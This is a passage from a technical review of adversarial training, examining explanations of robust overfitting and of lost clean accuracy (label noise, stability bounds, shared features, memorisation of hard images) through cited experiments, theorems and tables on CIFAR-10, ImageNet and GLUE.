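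Wang and colleagues' explanation overlaps with the label-noise account. In both, the network learns to answer "cat" for images with evidence of a dog, and real dogs become easier to attack. The accounts differ on whether people would see the dog in those images, which the correlation between classes does not test. They also differ on the learning rate. If wrong labels are enough to cause overfitting, it should eventually appear at any learning rate that lets the network fit those labels. Wang and colleagues predict overfitting only if something upsets the balance, and they report none at a fixed rate. Dong and colleagues did see overfitting at a fixed rate, and so did Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*.

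| Runs on CIFAR-10 | Network | Fixed learning rate | Weight decay | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | No |
| Dong and colleagues | Wide ResNet | 0.1 | None | Yes |
| Xiao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | Yes |

A sudden drop in the learning rate is therefore not necessary for robust overfitting. The first and third runs use the same kind of network and the same weight decay, which suggests that a constant, small learning rate is enough. The second run differs from the first in both network and weight decay, so it is unclear which mattered. Plausibly, large steps combined with weight decay keep a network from fitting its training set closely, and overfitting follows whenever the network can fit it. This reading is consistent with both explanations.

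The label-noise account in its simple form predicts that raising the attack radius after the learning rate drops will increase overfitting, because it should make more labels wrong. Wang and colleagues predict less overfitting, because a stronger attacker restores the balance. They tried radii of 10/255, 12/255 and 16/255 after the drop and found less overfitting. With 12/255, a network whose parameters were averaged over the course of training exceeded 57% accuracy under a 20-step attack. A radius of 16/255 made the network less robust.

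They also halved the learning rate instead of cutting it to a tenth, keeping the usual loss and hard labels. The averaged network then overfitted only slightly, so robust overfitting can fall a great deal without correcting the labels. Wrong labels alone are therefore not enough to cause severe overfitting, though they may still contribute when the network can memorise them.

Wang and colleagues object that theories borrowed from ordinary training, including memorisation of random labels and double descent, cannot explain why adversarial training overfits while ordinary training hardly does. This objection is weak against Dong and colleagues, because they attribute the label noise to the attack, which ordinary training does not use.

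### Sensitivity to single training images

Xiao and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to a lack of stability. A training method is uniformly stable if replacing any one training image hardly changes the resulting network's loss on any input. The network then cannot depend much on any individual image, so its average loss on new images must be close to its average loss on the training set.

For a convex loss and N training images, let S be the number of training steps, T, times their fixed size, α. Xiao and colleagues prove that the expected robust loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most

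$$L^2\alpha + \frac{D^2}{S} + \frac{2L^2S}{N} + 2LL_z\varepsilon S$$

Here L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the parameters, and D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. L_z is the same quantity as K in the random-label theorem, so both results depend on how an attack makes the gradient jump.

The first three terms also apply to ordinary training. The attack adds the last term, which grows with every step and, unlike the third, does not shrink with more training images. The second term falls as training continues, so the total falls at first and then rises, as robust test error does. The best time to stop therefore comes earlier when the radius is larger.

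This is an upper limit on the error, so it can rise even if the error does not. Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for some loss functions, the parameters learned from two training sets that differ in a single example must differ by at least an amount proportional to ε√T. In experiments at a fixed learning rate of 0.01, with radii from 2/255 to 10/255, robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fell faster at larger radii. This matches the theory, but the label-noise account predicts the same result.

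The label-noise and stability accounts differ on data quality. Label quality does not appear in the stability formula, and *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that uniform stability does not depend on the data distribution. Stability theory therefore gives no reason to expect less overfitting with cleaner training images. The data-quality runs of Dong and colleagues favour either label noise or the memorisation of hard examples as the explanation.

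Their frozen adversarial examples are a sharper test, although they were not designed as one. Because these images don't change in response to the network, the loss is an ordinary one and the extra term for the attack drops out of the formula. The theory then gives no reason for the network to overfit frozen adversarial examples more than unaltered images, but it clearly did. Instability caused by an attack that adapts to the network therefore cannot explain the result, at least at 16/255.

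The opposite test makes training more stable without changing the labels. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a provably uniformly stable training method that uses a smoothed version of the adversarial loss. The method reduced robust overfitting. This supports the stability account but does not rule out label noise, because a network that depends less on any single image is also less able to memorise a wrong label.

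### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. To measure this, they calculated how much each of the network's internal features contributes to the correct class's score on attacked test images, and averaged these contributions for each class. They then compared the averages between every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. A high total means the network relies on many of the same features for different classes.

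| Training radius | Shared-feature score at epoch 10 | At the most robust checkpoint | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

At 8/255, the average similarity between two classes fell from about 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the end. At larger radii, the network relied less on shared features throughout training, so it had fewer to lose. Wei and colleagues use this to explain why overfitting becomes milder above 8/255.

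They also analyse a model with three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. They prove that above a certain perturbation radius, adversarial training gives the shared features no weight, although using them would make the classifier more robust. Soft labels raise the radius at which this happens. The proof concerns the weights that minimise the loss, so it does not show that a network first learns the shared features and then drops them. The evidence for that sequence comes from the measurements, which are correlations, so a network that overfits for some other reason might lose its shared features as a side effect.

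A task with only two classes can help separate the label-noise account from the account based on the loss of shared features. A feature that both classes share cannot help tell them apart, so losing it should do no harm, but wrong labels could still cause overfitting. Donhauser and colleagues trained on such a task, using the digits 1 and 3, and robust accuracy fell late in training. The loss of shared features therefore cannot be the only cause of robust overfitting. The result does not support label noise either, because they had first removed the digits most likely to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

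The two accounts also imply different labels. Suppose people are certain that an attacked picture shows a car. Under the label-noise account, the hard label "car" is correct and needs no change. Wei and colleagues would expect the network to benefit from some weight on "truck", because training would no longer penalise the network for using wheels. One could test this by training one network on people's judgements of the attacked images and another on labels that always give some weight to similar classes. The soft labels that Wei and colleagues took from a second network cannot distinguish between the accounts, because they may reflect both real ambiguity in the picture and similarity between the classes.

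## Accuracy on ordinary inputs, where it falls and where it rises

Robust overfitting starts late in training, but most of the loss in clean accuracy appears well before then. The loss has shrunk since the early experiments, and in some settings training on adversarial examples raises clean accuracy. Any explanation based on wrong labels has to fit both facts.

### The cost today

Papers on robust models rarely report what a similar network scores with standard training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models had a mean clean accuracy of 87.5%, 12 points below the best standard model and 7.6 points below a standard network of the same or a related design. The gap to such a network was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and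 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. Only about half of the robust models could be compared with a standard network of exactly the same design. Using those alone reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 14 points and barely changes the CIFAR-10 gap.

The newest models in that comparison date from 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report a transformer with higher clean accuracy and similar robustness.

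| Dataset and radius | Robust model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust in Bunzel's comparison | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Most robust in Bunzel's comparison | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% | 96.08% |
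| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust in Bunzel's comparison | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The last column exaggerates how much accuracy robust models lose, because the best standard models also differ in design and some had far more training data. A fairer comparison for ImageNet uses the same design with standard and adversarial training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports clean accuracies of 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7% for three sizes of a transformer after standard training. The adversarially trained versions scored 74.5%, 75.3% and 75.8% on the 1,000 images used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). The loss is therefore roughly six or seven points, although the two sets of figures come from different test samples.

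Generated images have greatly improved the accuracy of adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a transformer on different mixtures of real images and images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Clean accuracy was 77.2% with real images alone, 88.9% when a tenth of the images were generated, and 94.4% when nine tenths were. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.9% to 73.8% over the same range. Some of this gain would probably occur without adversarial training, since transformers tend to overfit small datasets under any training method.

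Larger models and longer training added less. In a separate series of runs, using a larger transformer and training it five times as long raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.76%, close to the 96.0% of an older standard network trained without generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 500 million images, mostly generated, and reached 93.68% clean accuracy. From their scaling experiments, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much data and computing power are used.

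### Weak features that robust training gives up

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain the loss of clean accuracy with a toy problem. Inputs belong to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y for 95% of inputs and −y for the rest. The other d features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

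Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.04. Each weak feature points to the right class only 51.6% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the correct sign more than 99.99% of the time. A standard classifier therefore relies mainly on the weak features.

An attacker who may change each feature by 2η, or 0.08, can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.04 to −0.04. The average of the weak features then almost always indicates the wrong class, while the strong feature hardly changes. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier leads it to use only the strong feature, which gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Standard training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy.

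No other classifier can avoid the conflict. An attacked positive input usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that look negative. About 5% of unaltered negative inputs look the same. Since these attacked positives are 19 times as common as these negatives, a classifier with a clean error of 1% can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. More data would not help, because the conflict comes from the distribution.

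Whether this explanation involves wrong labels depends on what makes a label right. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in this problem does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition, and the arithmetic supports this. For a typical attacked input in the example above, the strong feature favours the inherited label by 19 to 1, but the weak features together favour the other class by e³² to 1, or about 80 trillion to 1. The inherited label is therefore almost certainly wrong under the true label distribution, which makes the toy problem an extreme case of the noise that Dong and colleagues describe.

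The labels are right only if the strong feature defines the class, much as shape does for people looking at photographs. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people sometimes score lower than networks on benchmarks because people, like robust networks, ignore fragile features that help there. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in real image datasets are well separated, and they deny that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent in those datasets.

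### When correct labels make the simplest fit worse

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an explanation in which every label is correct under any definition. As in the linear regression of Donhauser and colleagues, the labels contain no noise and the learner chooses the exact fit with the smallest norm. Adding correctly labelled inputs can make this fit worse, even though it rules out some wrong ones.

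In their three-dimensional example, the correct answer is 2x₁ + 0x₂ + 2x₃, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with answer 2. The smallest-norm weights that fit it are (0, 0, 2). An altered input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 2, is then added. The smallest-norm weights that fit both inputs are (1, 1, 2), because dividing the 2 evenly between the first two coordinates gives a smaller norm than putting it all on the first. The added input halves the error in the first weight but creates an error in the second.

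The effect on clean error depends on how much each coordinate varies among ordinary inputs. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances of 1 and 10. The mean squared error is then the sum, over all coordinates, of the coordinate's variance times the squared error in its weight.

| Training data | Learned weights | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| One labelled input | (0, 0, 2) | 4 |
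| The same input and its altered version | (1, 1, 2) | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Both, with unlabelled inputs | (1.82, 0.18, 2) | 0.36 |

If both variances were 1, the altered input would have reduced the error from 4 to 2. In general, with true weights θ₁ and θ₂ and variances λ₁ and λ₂ for the first two coordinates, the altered input does harm exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

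With the weights above, the second variance must therefore be more than three times the first. The harm arises because the norm that the learner minimises does not match the directions in which real inputs vary. The harm disappears when the variances are equal, or when there is enough data to determine all the weights.

The last row of the table uses robust self-training. A standard model first labels a large set of unlabelled inputs. A second model must then fit the labelled data and give the same answer for an input and its altered version. Among the models that do this, the method picks the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard model's, instead of the one with the smallest weights. In the example, the second coordinate varies a lot across the unlabelled inputs, so the method puts little weight on it. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited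 unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard fit in this kind of regression, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

Robust self-training recovers only part of the clean accuracy that neural networks lose in adversarial training. With 500,000 unlabelled images on CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training by 4.5 points, to 91.8%, and robust accuracy by 12.7 points, to 58.5%. Standard training with the same extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, 4.6 points higher. At a smaller radius, however, robust self-training gave better clean accuracy than standard training on labelled images alone, at every training-set size tested.

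Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the clean-accuracy gap between standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. Tsipras and colleagues had reported almost the opposite, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were more. The two findings can both hold, because Min and colleagues (2020), cited by Raghunathan and colleagues, proved that for small perturbations the gap first widens with more data and then closes.

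The benefit of extra data also helps to separate two versions of the label-noise account. If attacks made inherited labels systematically wrong, new images attacked in the same way would have the same errors and the loss of clean accuracy should persist, whereas errors that act like random noise should average out. The gains from labelled and unlabelled images are therefore evidence against a systematic mismatch as the main cause of the loss, but not against random noise. The generated images are weaker evidence, because Wu and colleagues used TRADES, which does not assign a fixed label to the attacked image.

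### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used attacked images to raise accuracy on clean images rather than to defend against attacks. Their method, AdvProp, changes batch normalisation, a common type of layer. Batch normalisation rescales each internal feature by its mean and spread over the current batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. AdvProp trains on clean and attacked versions of every batch, with separate normalisation layers for each version and the rest of the network shared. At test time the network drops the normalisation layers for attacked images.

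The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet with attacks of up to 4/255. "Mixed training" uses both clean and attacked images with shared normalisation layers.

| Network | Standard training | Mixed training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Mixed training and AdvProp both use inherited labels at the same radius, so wrong labels alone cannot explain why ResNet-50 loses 3.2 points with mixed training and gains 0.4 with AdvProp. Larger networks gained more from AdvProp than smaller ones. This is hard to reconcile with the label-noise account, because larger networks memorise more easily and wrong labels should hurt them more. The smallest EfficientNet did best with a radius of 1/255 and the largest with 4/255.

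Xie and colleagues attribute the gains to keeping separate means and spreads, because they think clean and attacked images come from different distributions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. Clean accuracy was 88.1% with fully shared normalisation and 94.9% with fully separate layers, when the network used the layers for clean images. Separating only the learned scales and shifts gave 94.7%, whereas separating only the means and spreads gave 89.2%. Attacking the images also changed the means and spreads no more than random noise of the same size would. The researchers conclude that the two sets of layers serve two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness.

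AdvProp therefore does not remove the conflict between those tasks. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the network had a robust accuracy of 0.1% with the clean layers and 46.2% with the adversarial ones, which reduced clean accuracy to 82.8%. In effect, one network contains both an accurate classifier and a robust one. But the shared layers had learned from every inherited label and still supported 94.9% clean accuracy, so those labels had not done lasting damage to most of the network. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp greatly increases the computation needed for training, and that accuracy drops severely, to 66.8%, when training lasts only 15 epochs.

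In *RobustART* (2021), mixed training on ImageNet with a radius of only 0.5/255 raised the clean accuracy of transformers and MLP-Mixers, which also have no convolutions, but lowered that of convolutional networks. People barely notice attacks four times as large, so almost no labels can have become wrong. Label noise therefore can't be the cause of the loss in convolutional networks, and it doesn't explain the gain in the other two.

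### Perturbed word embeddings

Adversarial training often improves accuracy on text. A language model represents each word or part of a word by a list of numbers, called an embedding. FreeLB (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbs these numbers while the model learns a specific task, and limits the overall length of the perturbation. It takes several attack steps, averages the parameter gradients from all of them, and updates the model once.

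On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. On development data, RoBERTa-large's score for judging whether sentences are grammatical, a task with 8,500 training examples, rose from 67.6 to 71.1. Its accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task with 393,000 examples, rose only from 90.2% to 90.6%. This fits Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can help when data are scarce, though the tasks differ in many ways besides size.

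Changing a word can easily change the correct label, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. FreeLB instead shifts the embeddings slightly and assumes that this preserves the meaning. Nobody can check this directly, because a shifted embedding usually does not correspond to a word that a person could read. If the assumption holds, the label-noise account predicts no harm to accuracy, which is consistent with the results, but it does not predict an improvement.

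The improvement may not depend on the perturbations being adversarial either. It may be enough to make predictions change less around each training example. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for a logical-reasoning competition that scored 57.53 whether it used FreeLB or a method that rewards consistent predictions and needs less computation. Its developers dropped FreeLB from their larger model because of the extra computation.

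### Training sets with wrong labels

Adversarial training can also protect clean accuracy when the dataset contains wrong labels. In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) randomly changed 20% or 40% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. By epoch 100, standard training fitted the wrong labels as well as the correct ones, and clean test accuracy had risen and then fallen. Under adversarial training, the network still fitted the wrong labels much less well, and clean test accuracy showed no obvious late fall. On MNIST it ended close to the accuracy with correct labels, while on CIFAR-10 the wrong labels still lowered it somewhat.

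They attribute the difference to smoothing. Adversarial training pushes the network to answer "dog" throughout the permitted radius around a cat mislabelled "dog", but also to answer "cat" throughout the radius around each correctly labelled cat nearby. The correctly labelled cats are more numerous, so their label tends to prevail. In support of this, the network's predictions around mislabelled images stayed less certain under adversarial training than under standard training.

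A mislabelled image is easy to attack, often in a single PGD step, and the number of steps needed has been proposed as a way to find wrong labels. But unusual images with correct labels also need few steps, so this measure cannot cleanly separate the two.

The smoothing argument for why adversarial training resists annotators' errors does not apply as easily to the errors that the attack creates. If training resisted those too, the label-noise account would have little to explain. Correct labels on similar images can outweigh an annotator's mistake. But when an attack makes a cat look like a dog, the inherited label "cat" matches the label on the original image and on every other altered version of it. In CIFAR-10, altered dogs never coincide with altered cats at the usual radius, so no correct label directly contradicts the wrong one.

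## Experiments on hard examples and memorisation

The data-quality experiments of Dong and colleagues could not separate mislabelled images from hard ones with correct labels. Later experiments isolate the hard images and remove them, train only on them, or change their labels. This gives better evidence of whether the labels are the cause.

### Scoring difficulty

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, score an image by its loss during adversarial training. At every epoch they attack the image using the current network and record the loss, and they then average these losses over the whole run. The difficulty of an image x is its rank on this average, L̄, within the training set:

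$$d(x)=P\big(\bar L(x)>\bar L(\tilde x)\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(\bar L(x)=\bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

where x̃ is a random training image. An image with a higher average loss than 45,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images scores about 0.9. Liu and colleagues found that the design of the network and the length of training hardly affect the score. But it is only a ranking, so a tenth of the images always score above 0.9, even if a better network finds all of them easier.

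*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores each image more simply, by how often the network misclassifies it during training.

A hard image is not necessarily a memorised one, and memorisation has a score of its own. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it for a training image x with label y as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=P\big(f(x)=y \mid x \text{ in training set}\big)-P\big(f(x)=y \mid x \text{ left out}\big)$$

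An image's memorisation score is the difference between how often networks classify it correctly when they were trained on it and when they were not. If those rates are 95% and 15%, the score is 0.8. Retraining without each image in turn would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 4,000 networks on random 70% samples of CIFAR-100. For each image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not.

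None of these scores identifies wrong labels. Feldman and Zhang describe the images with the highest memorisation scores as a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, and Liu and colleagues found a similar mixture among their hardest images.

### Training on easy or hard images alone

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 from each class. On the easiest images, PGD training at 8/255 produced no robust overfitting. On random images, the usual overfitting appeared. On the hardest images, the network eventually fitted its training set, but its robust accuracy on test images stayed close to chance throughout. Training for three times as long, using other learning rates or changing the optimiser did not help.

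Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison and measured clean accuracy as well.

| 10,000 training images | Standard training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Under standard training, the hardest images give 77.6% accuracy, almost as high as the easiest images give. This would be surprising if most of their labels were wrong. It doesn't prove the labels are right, since Wallace reached 49.7% with a training set in which every label was wrong, but 77.6% is much higher. Annotators' mistakes are therefore probably not why these images are useless for adversarial training.

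This does not rule out the kind of error Dong and colleagues describe, where the attack itself makes a correct label wrong. Hard images may well lie near the boundary between classes, and in the example with two Gaussian classes, attacks shifted the true label distribution most for inputs near that boundary.

When Liu and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10, they divided the images into ten groups by difficulty and tracked the loss on four of them. The loss on the easiest group fell first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hardest group and a moderately hard one, while the robust test error rose. This timing fits the idea that fitting hard images causes overfitting, but many other things also change when the learning rate drops. The runs on separate subsets are stronger evidence because only the choice of images differed between them.

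### Difficulty and the Lipschitz bound

Liu and colleagues support these findings with two theorems. One concerns a linear classifier and a mixture of Gaussian classes like those in the earlier example. Component k of the mixture has its two class centres at a distance r_k on either side of zero, so a small r_k means that the classes overlap and the examples are hard. If the classifier trains only on examples from component l, its robust error on the whole mixture is

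$$R=\sum_k p_k\,P\big(Z>r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big)$$

where p_k is the share of component k, Z is a standard normal variable, and g measures how closely the learned direction matches the true one. Since g rises with r_l, training on easier examples gives a lower robust error.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that the error gap between easy and hard training sets always widens with the radius. In the formula, the gap can widen at first and then narrow. For test examples with r = 2.5, if g is 0.4 after training on hard examples and 0.8 after training on easy ones, the errors without an attack are 15.9% and 2.3%, a gap of 13.6 points. The gap grows to 38.3 points at ε = 1.5 but falls to 34.1 at ε = 2, because by then the attack often succeeds against both classifiers.

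The other theorem covers neural networks and uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in the network's output to the change in input that caused it. A network with a large constant can change its answer sharply over a short distance. For a network with p parameters, N training images and d input values per image, the theorem gives approximately

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\gamma}{27}\sqrt{\frac{N d}{c\,p\,\log(4WJ/\gamma)}},\qquad \gamma=\sigma^2+h^2-C$$

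Here c describes how the inputs are spread out, and W and J describe the range of the parameters and their effect on the output. C is the mean squared error on the attacked training images, and h is how far an attacker can move the output both up and down. The bound applies only when γ is positive, which requires C to be small. As the network fits its training set, C falls and the bound rises. Liu and colleagues take this as an explanation of overfitting late in training.

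In the theorem, σ² represents difficulty and is defined as the variance of the true label given the input. With labels of +1 and −1, an input that is 90% likely to be positive has a variance of 0.36. An input whose label is certain, such as an unmistakable cat in a strange pose, has a variance of zero. This definition matters for the label-noise claim because it equates difficulty with ambiguity, which is close to what Dong and colleagues mean by noise.

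The attack also can't make up for a σ² of zero. The output must stay between −1 and +1, so if an attacker can move it by h in both directions, the worst error on that image is at least 2h. Therefore h² is at most C/4, and γ is below zero whenever the labels are certain. This means the theorem gives no information about hard images with unambiguous labels, and the radius adds almost nothing to the bound once the training error is small.

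Liu and colleagues could not compute the Lipschitz constant of a real network, so they estimated an upper limit for it. The table gives their estimates in units of 10,000, for networks trained on different sets of 10,000 images.

| Training images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 5.9 | 6.1 | 14.5 |
| Random | 29.0 | 80.0 | 93.6 |
| Hardest | 72.4 | 117.6 | 567.2 |

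At 8/255, the limit is about 39 times as high for the hardest images as for the easiest. This is what one would expect if fitting hard images makes the network's response more abrupt, but it does not confirm the theorem, which is about a lower limit. The theorem's figure is also far smaller, at about 0.06 times γ for 10,000 images and roughly 11 million parameters, ignoring c and the logarithm.

### Removing, withholding and relabelling hard images

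Lee and colleagues removed 10,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set, choosing either the easiest or the hardest, and trained adversarially on the rest.

| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the easy images reduced robustness, as training on less data usually does. Removing the hard images, a fifth of the training set, raised robust accuracy by about 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The gain in robustness was smaller at smaller perturbation radii. Training on the hard images therefore helps the network classify unperturbed images but makes it easier to attack.

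Robust accuracy improved until about 20% of the training images had been removed, and then declined. Liu and colleagues similarly found that adding harder images to the easiest 10,000 improved robustness, but only if they stopped training early. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer softening the labels of hard images to discarding them.

To check that the network memorises these images, Lee and colleagues withheld the 5,000 hardest and trained on the other 45,000. The network's robust accuracy on the withheld images was close to 0%, but it reached up to 100% when they were included in the training set. In contrast, the network classified many easy images correctly under attack without having trained on them. By Feldman's definition, adversarial training therefore fits the hardest images almost entirely by memorising them.

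The near-zero accuracy under attack shows that the network has no robust evidence for these labels, but it does not show that the network has evidence against them. Random guessing gets 10% of CIFAR-10 images right, and an attacker can push accuracy well below that on any images for which the network's predictions are uncertain.

Lee and colleagues then gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images and trained on the full set. Robust accuracy followed almost the same curve as with the original labels, including its late fall. Random labels on 5,000 easy images lowered robust accuracy throughout training. On its own, the result for hard images could mean either that the damage from these images has nothing to do with their labels, or that their original labels are already so poor that random ones are no worse.

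Clean accuracy fell when Lee and colleagues randomised the labels of the hard images, so the original labels must have contained correct information that the network was using on unaltered photographs. Replacing mostly correct labels with mostly wrong ones lowered clean accuracy but barely reduced robustness, so the harm to robustness can't depend much on annotators' errors. It could still depend on errors made by the attack, if the attack removes whatever the original label correctly described.

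Lee and colleagues explain why attacks affect hard images most. In a logistic model, a training example's effect on the parameters grows with the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. An attack of size 0.5 raises that probability from 1.8% to 2.9% for an example at distance 4 from the boundary, and from 26.9% to 37.8% for one at distance 1. Consistent with this, the measured average error on the 10,000 hardest training images rose considerably as the attack radius grew from zero to 8/255, while the error on the easiest barely changed.

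Their attempt to prove that hard images reduce robustness is less convincing. In their model, ordinary images have one robust feature and many fragile ones. Hard images lack the robust feature but have a private one that withstands attacks in training and fails on new images. This setup already assumes much of the conclusion. Adding hard images to the training set shifts weight from the robust feature to the private one. But the private feature is zero in a new ordinary image, so the shift only shrinks the classifier's output and cannot change its sign. The predicted loss on ordinary images comes entirely from a constant term in the classifier, which should be zero with two symmetric classes.

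### Images that no model learns robustly

A difficulty score from a single run may partly reflect chance. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung looked for CIFAR-10 images that are hard in every run. They trained 60 models of each network design with a perturbation limit of 8/255, using six training methods with ten random starts each. Two of the methods were PGD training and TRADES, and each of the other four used soft labels from a different teacher. They tested every model at its most robust checkpoint and called a training image robustly unlearnable if all 60 models misclassified it under attack.

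| Network, smallest to largest | Wrong in all 60 models | Wrong in all ten PGD models | Wrong in all ten models with the least confident teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 13,898 | 11,926 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 8,360 | 10,464 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 2,816 | 9,744 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 2,608 | 9,682 |

The figure of 1,559 is somewhat uncertain because the paper also prints it for CIFAR-100, perhaps through a copying slip. However, the figure for the slightly smaller WRN-28-10 suggests that 1,559 is about right.

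Lee and Chung argue that these images are not corrupted data, because their number depends so strongly on network size. Whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on the network, so if most of MobileNet-V2's 8,979 images were mislabelled, a larger network that had learned what cats and dogs look like should disagree with those labels at least as often. But for at least 7,420 of those images, one or more of the WRN-34-10 models gave the expected answer.

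The same reasoning makes it less likely that label errors created by the attack explain the unlearnable images. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks change what people see more than attacks on less robust networks do. Larger networks are generally more robust, so attacks on them should produce more wrong inherited labels, yet fewer images are unlearnable. The 8,979 images are also 18% of the training set, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues judged that the original label no longer fitted about 7% of attacked test images, even with strong attacks on a very robust network.

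One weakness in this argument is that Lee and Chung tested the models on images from the models' own training set, so a large network may give the expected answer because it has already memorised the image by the time robustness peaks. The last column of the table suggests this. When the training target came from the teacher that was least confident about these images, the number of misclassified images fell only from 11,926 to 9,682 as the networks grew. Large networks may therefore get the images right mainly when they are trained to. But the students may also have copied the teacher's mistakes, which would give the same numbers. Withholding the images from a large network, as Lee and colleagues did with their 5,000, would show whether it can classify them correctly without memorising them.

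For ResNet-18, the unlearnable set also grows with the perturbation radius, from 38 images at 2/255 to 642 at 4/255, 5,217 at 8/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. Label errors in the original dataset cannot explain this growth, because their number does not depend on the strength of the attack. A stronger attack could enlarge the set by making more labels wrong, or by weakening the evidence for labels that are still correct.

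The earlier result that shuffled labels do no extra harm comes from this set of images. Lee and Chung found that a ResNet-18 could fit random labels on all 5,217 images with nearly 100% robust accuracy. When they randomised the labels of the same number of learnable images instead, robust test accuracy fell severely. They also built smaller training sets and replaced up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones. The late fall in robustness grew as they replaced more images.

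They also compared a ResNet-18 at its most robust checkpoint with the same network at the end of PGD training. By the end, it had lost robustness on 10.2% of the test images and gained it on 3.3%. Without an attack, the final network still correctly classified over 95% of the images on which it had lost robustness. Memorising the unlearnable images apparently leaves the network able to classify unattacked images but reduces the margin by which it gets them right.

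### Why memorising rare images helps clean accuracy

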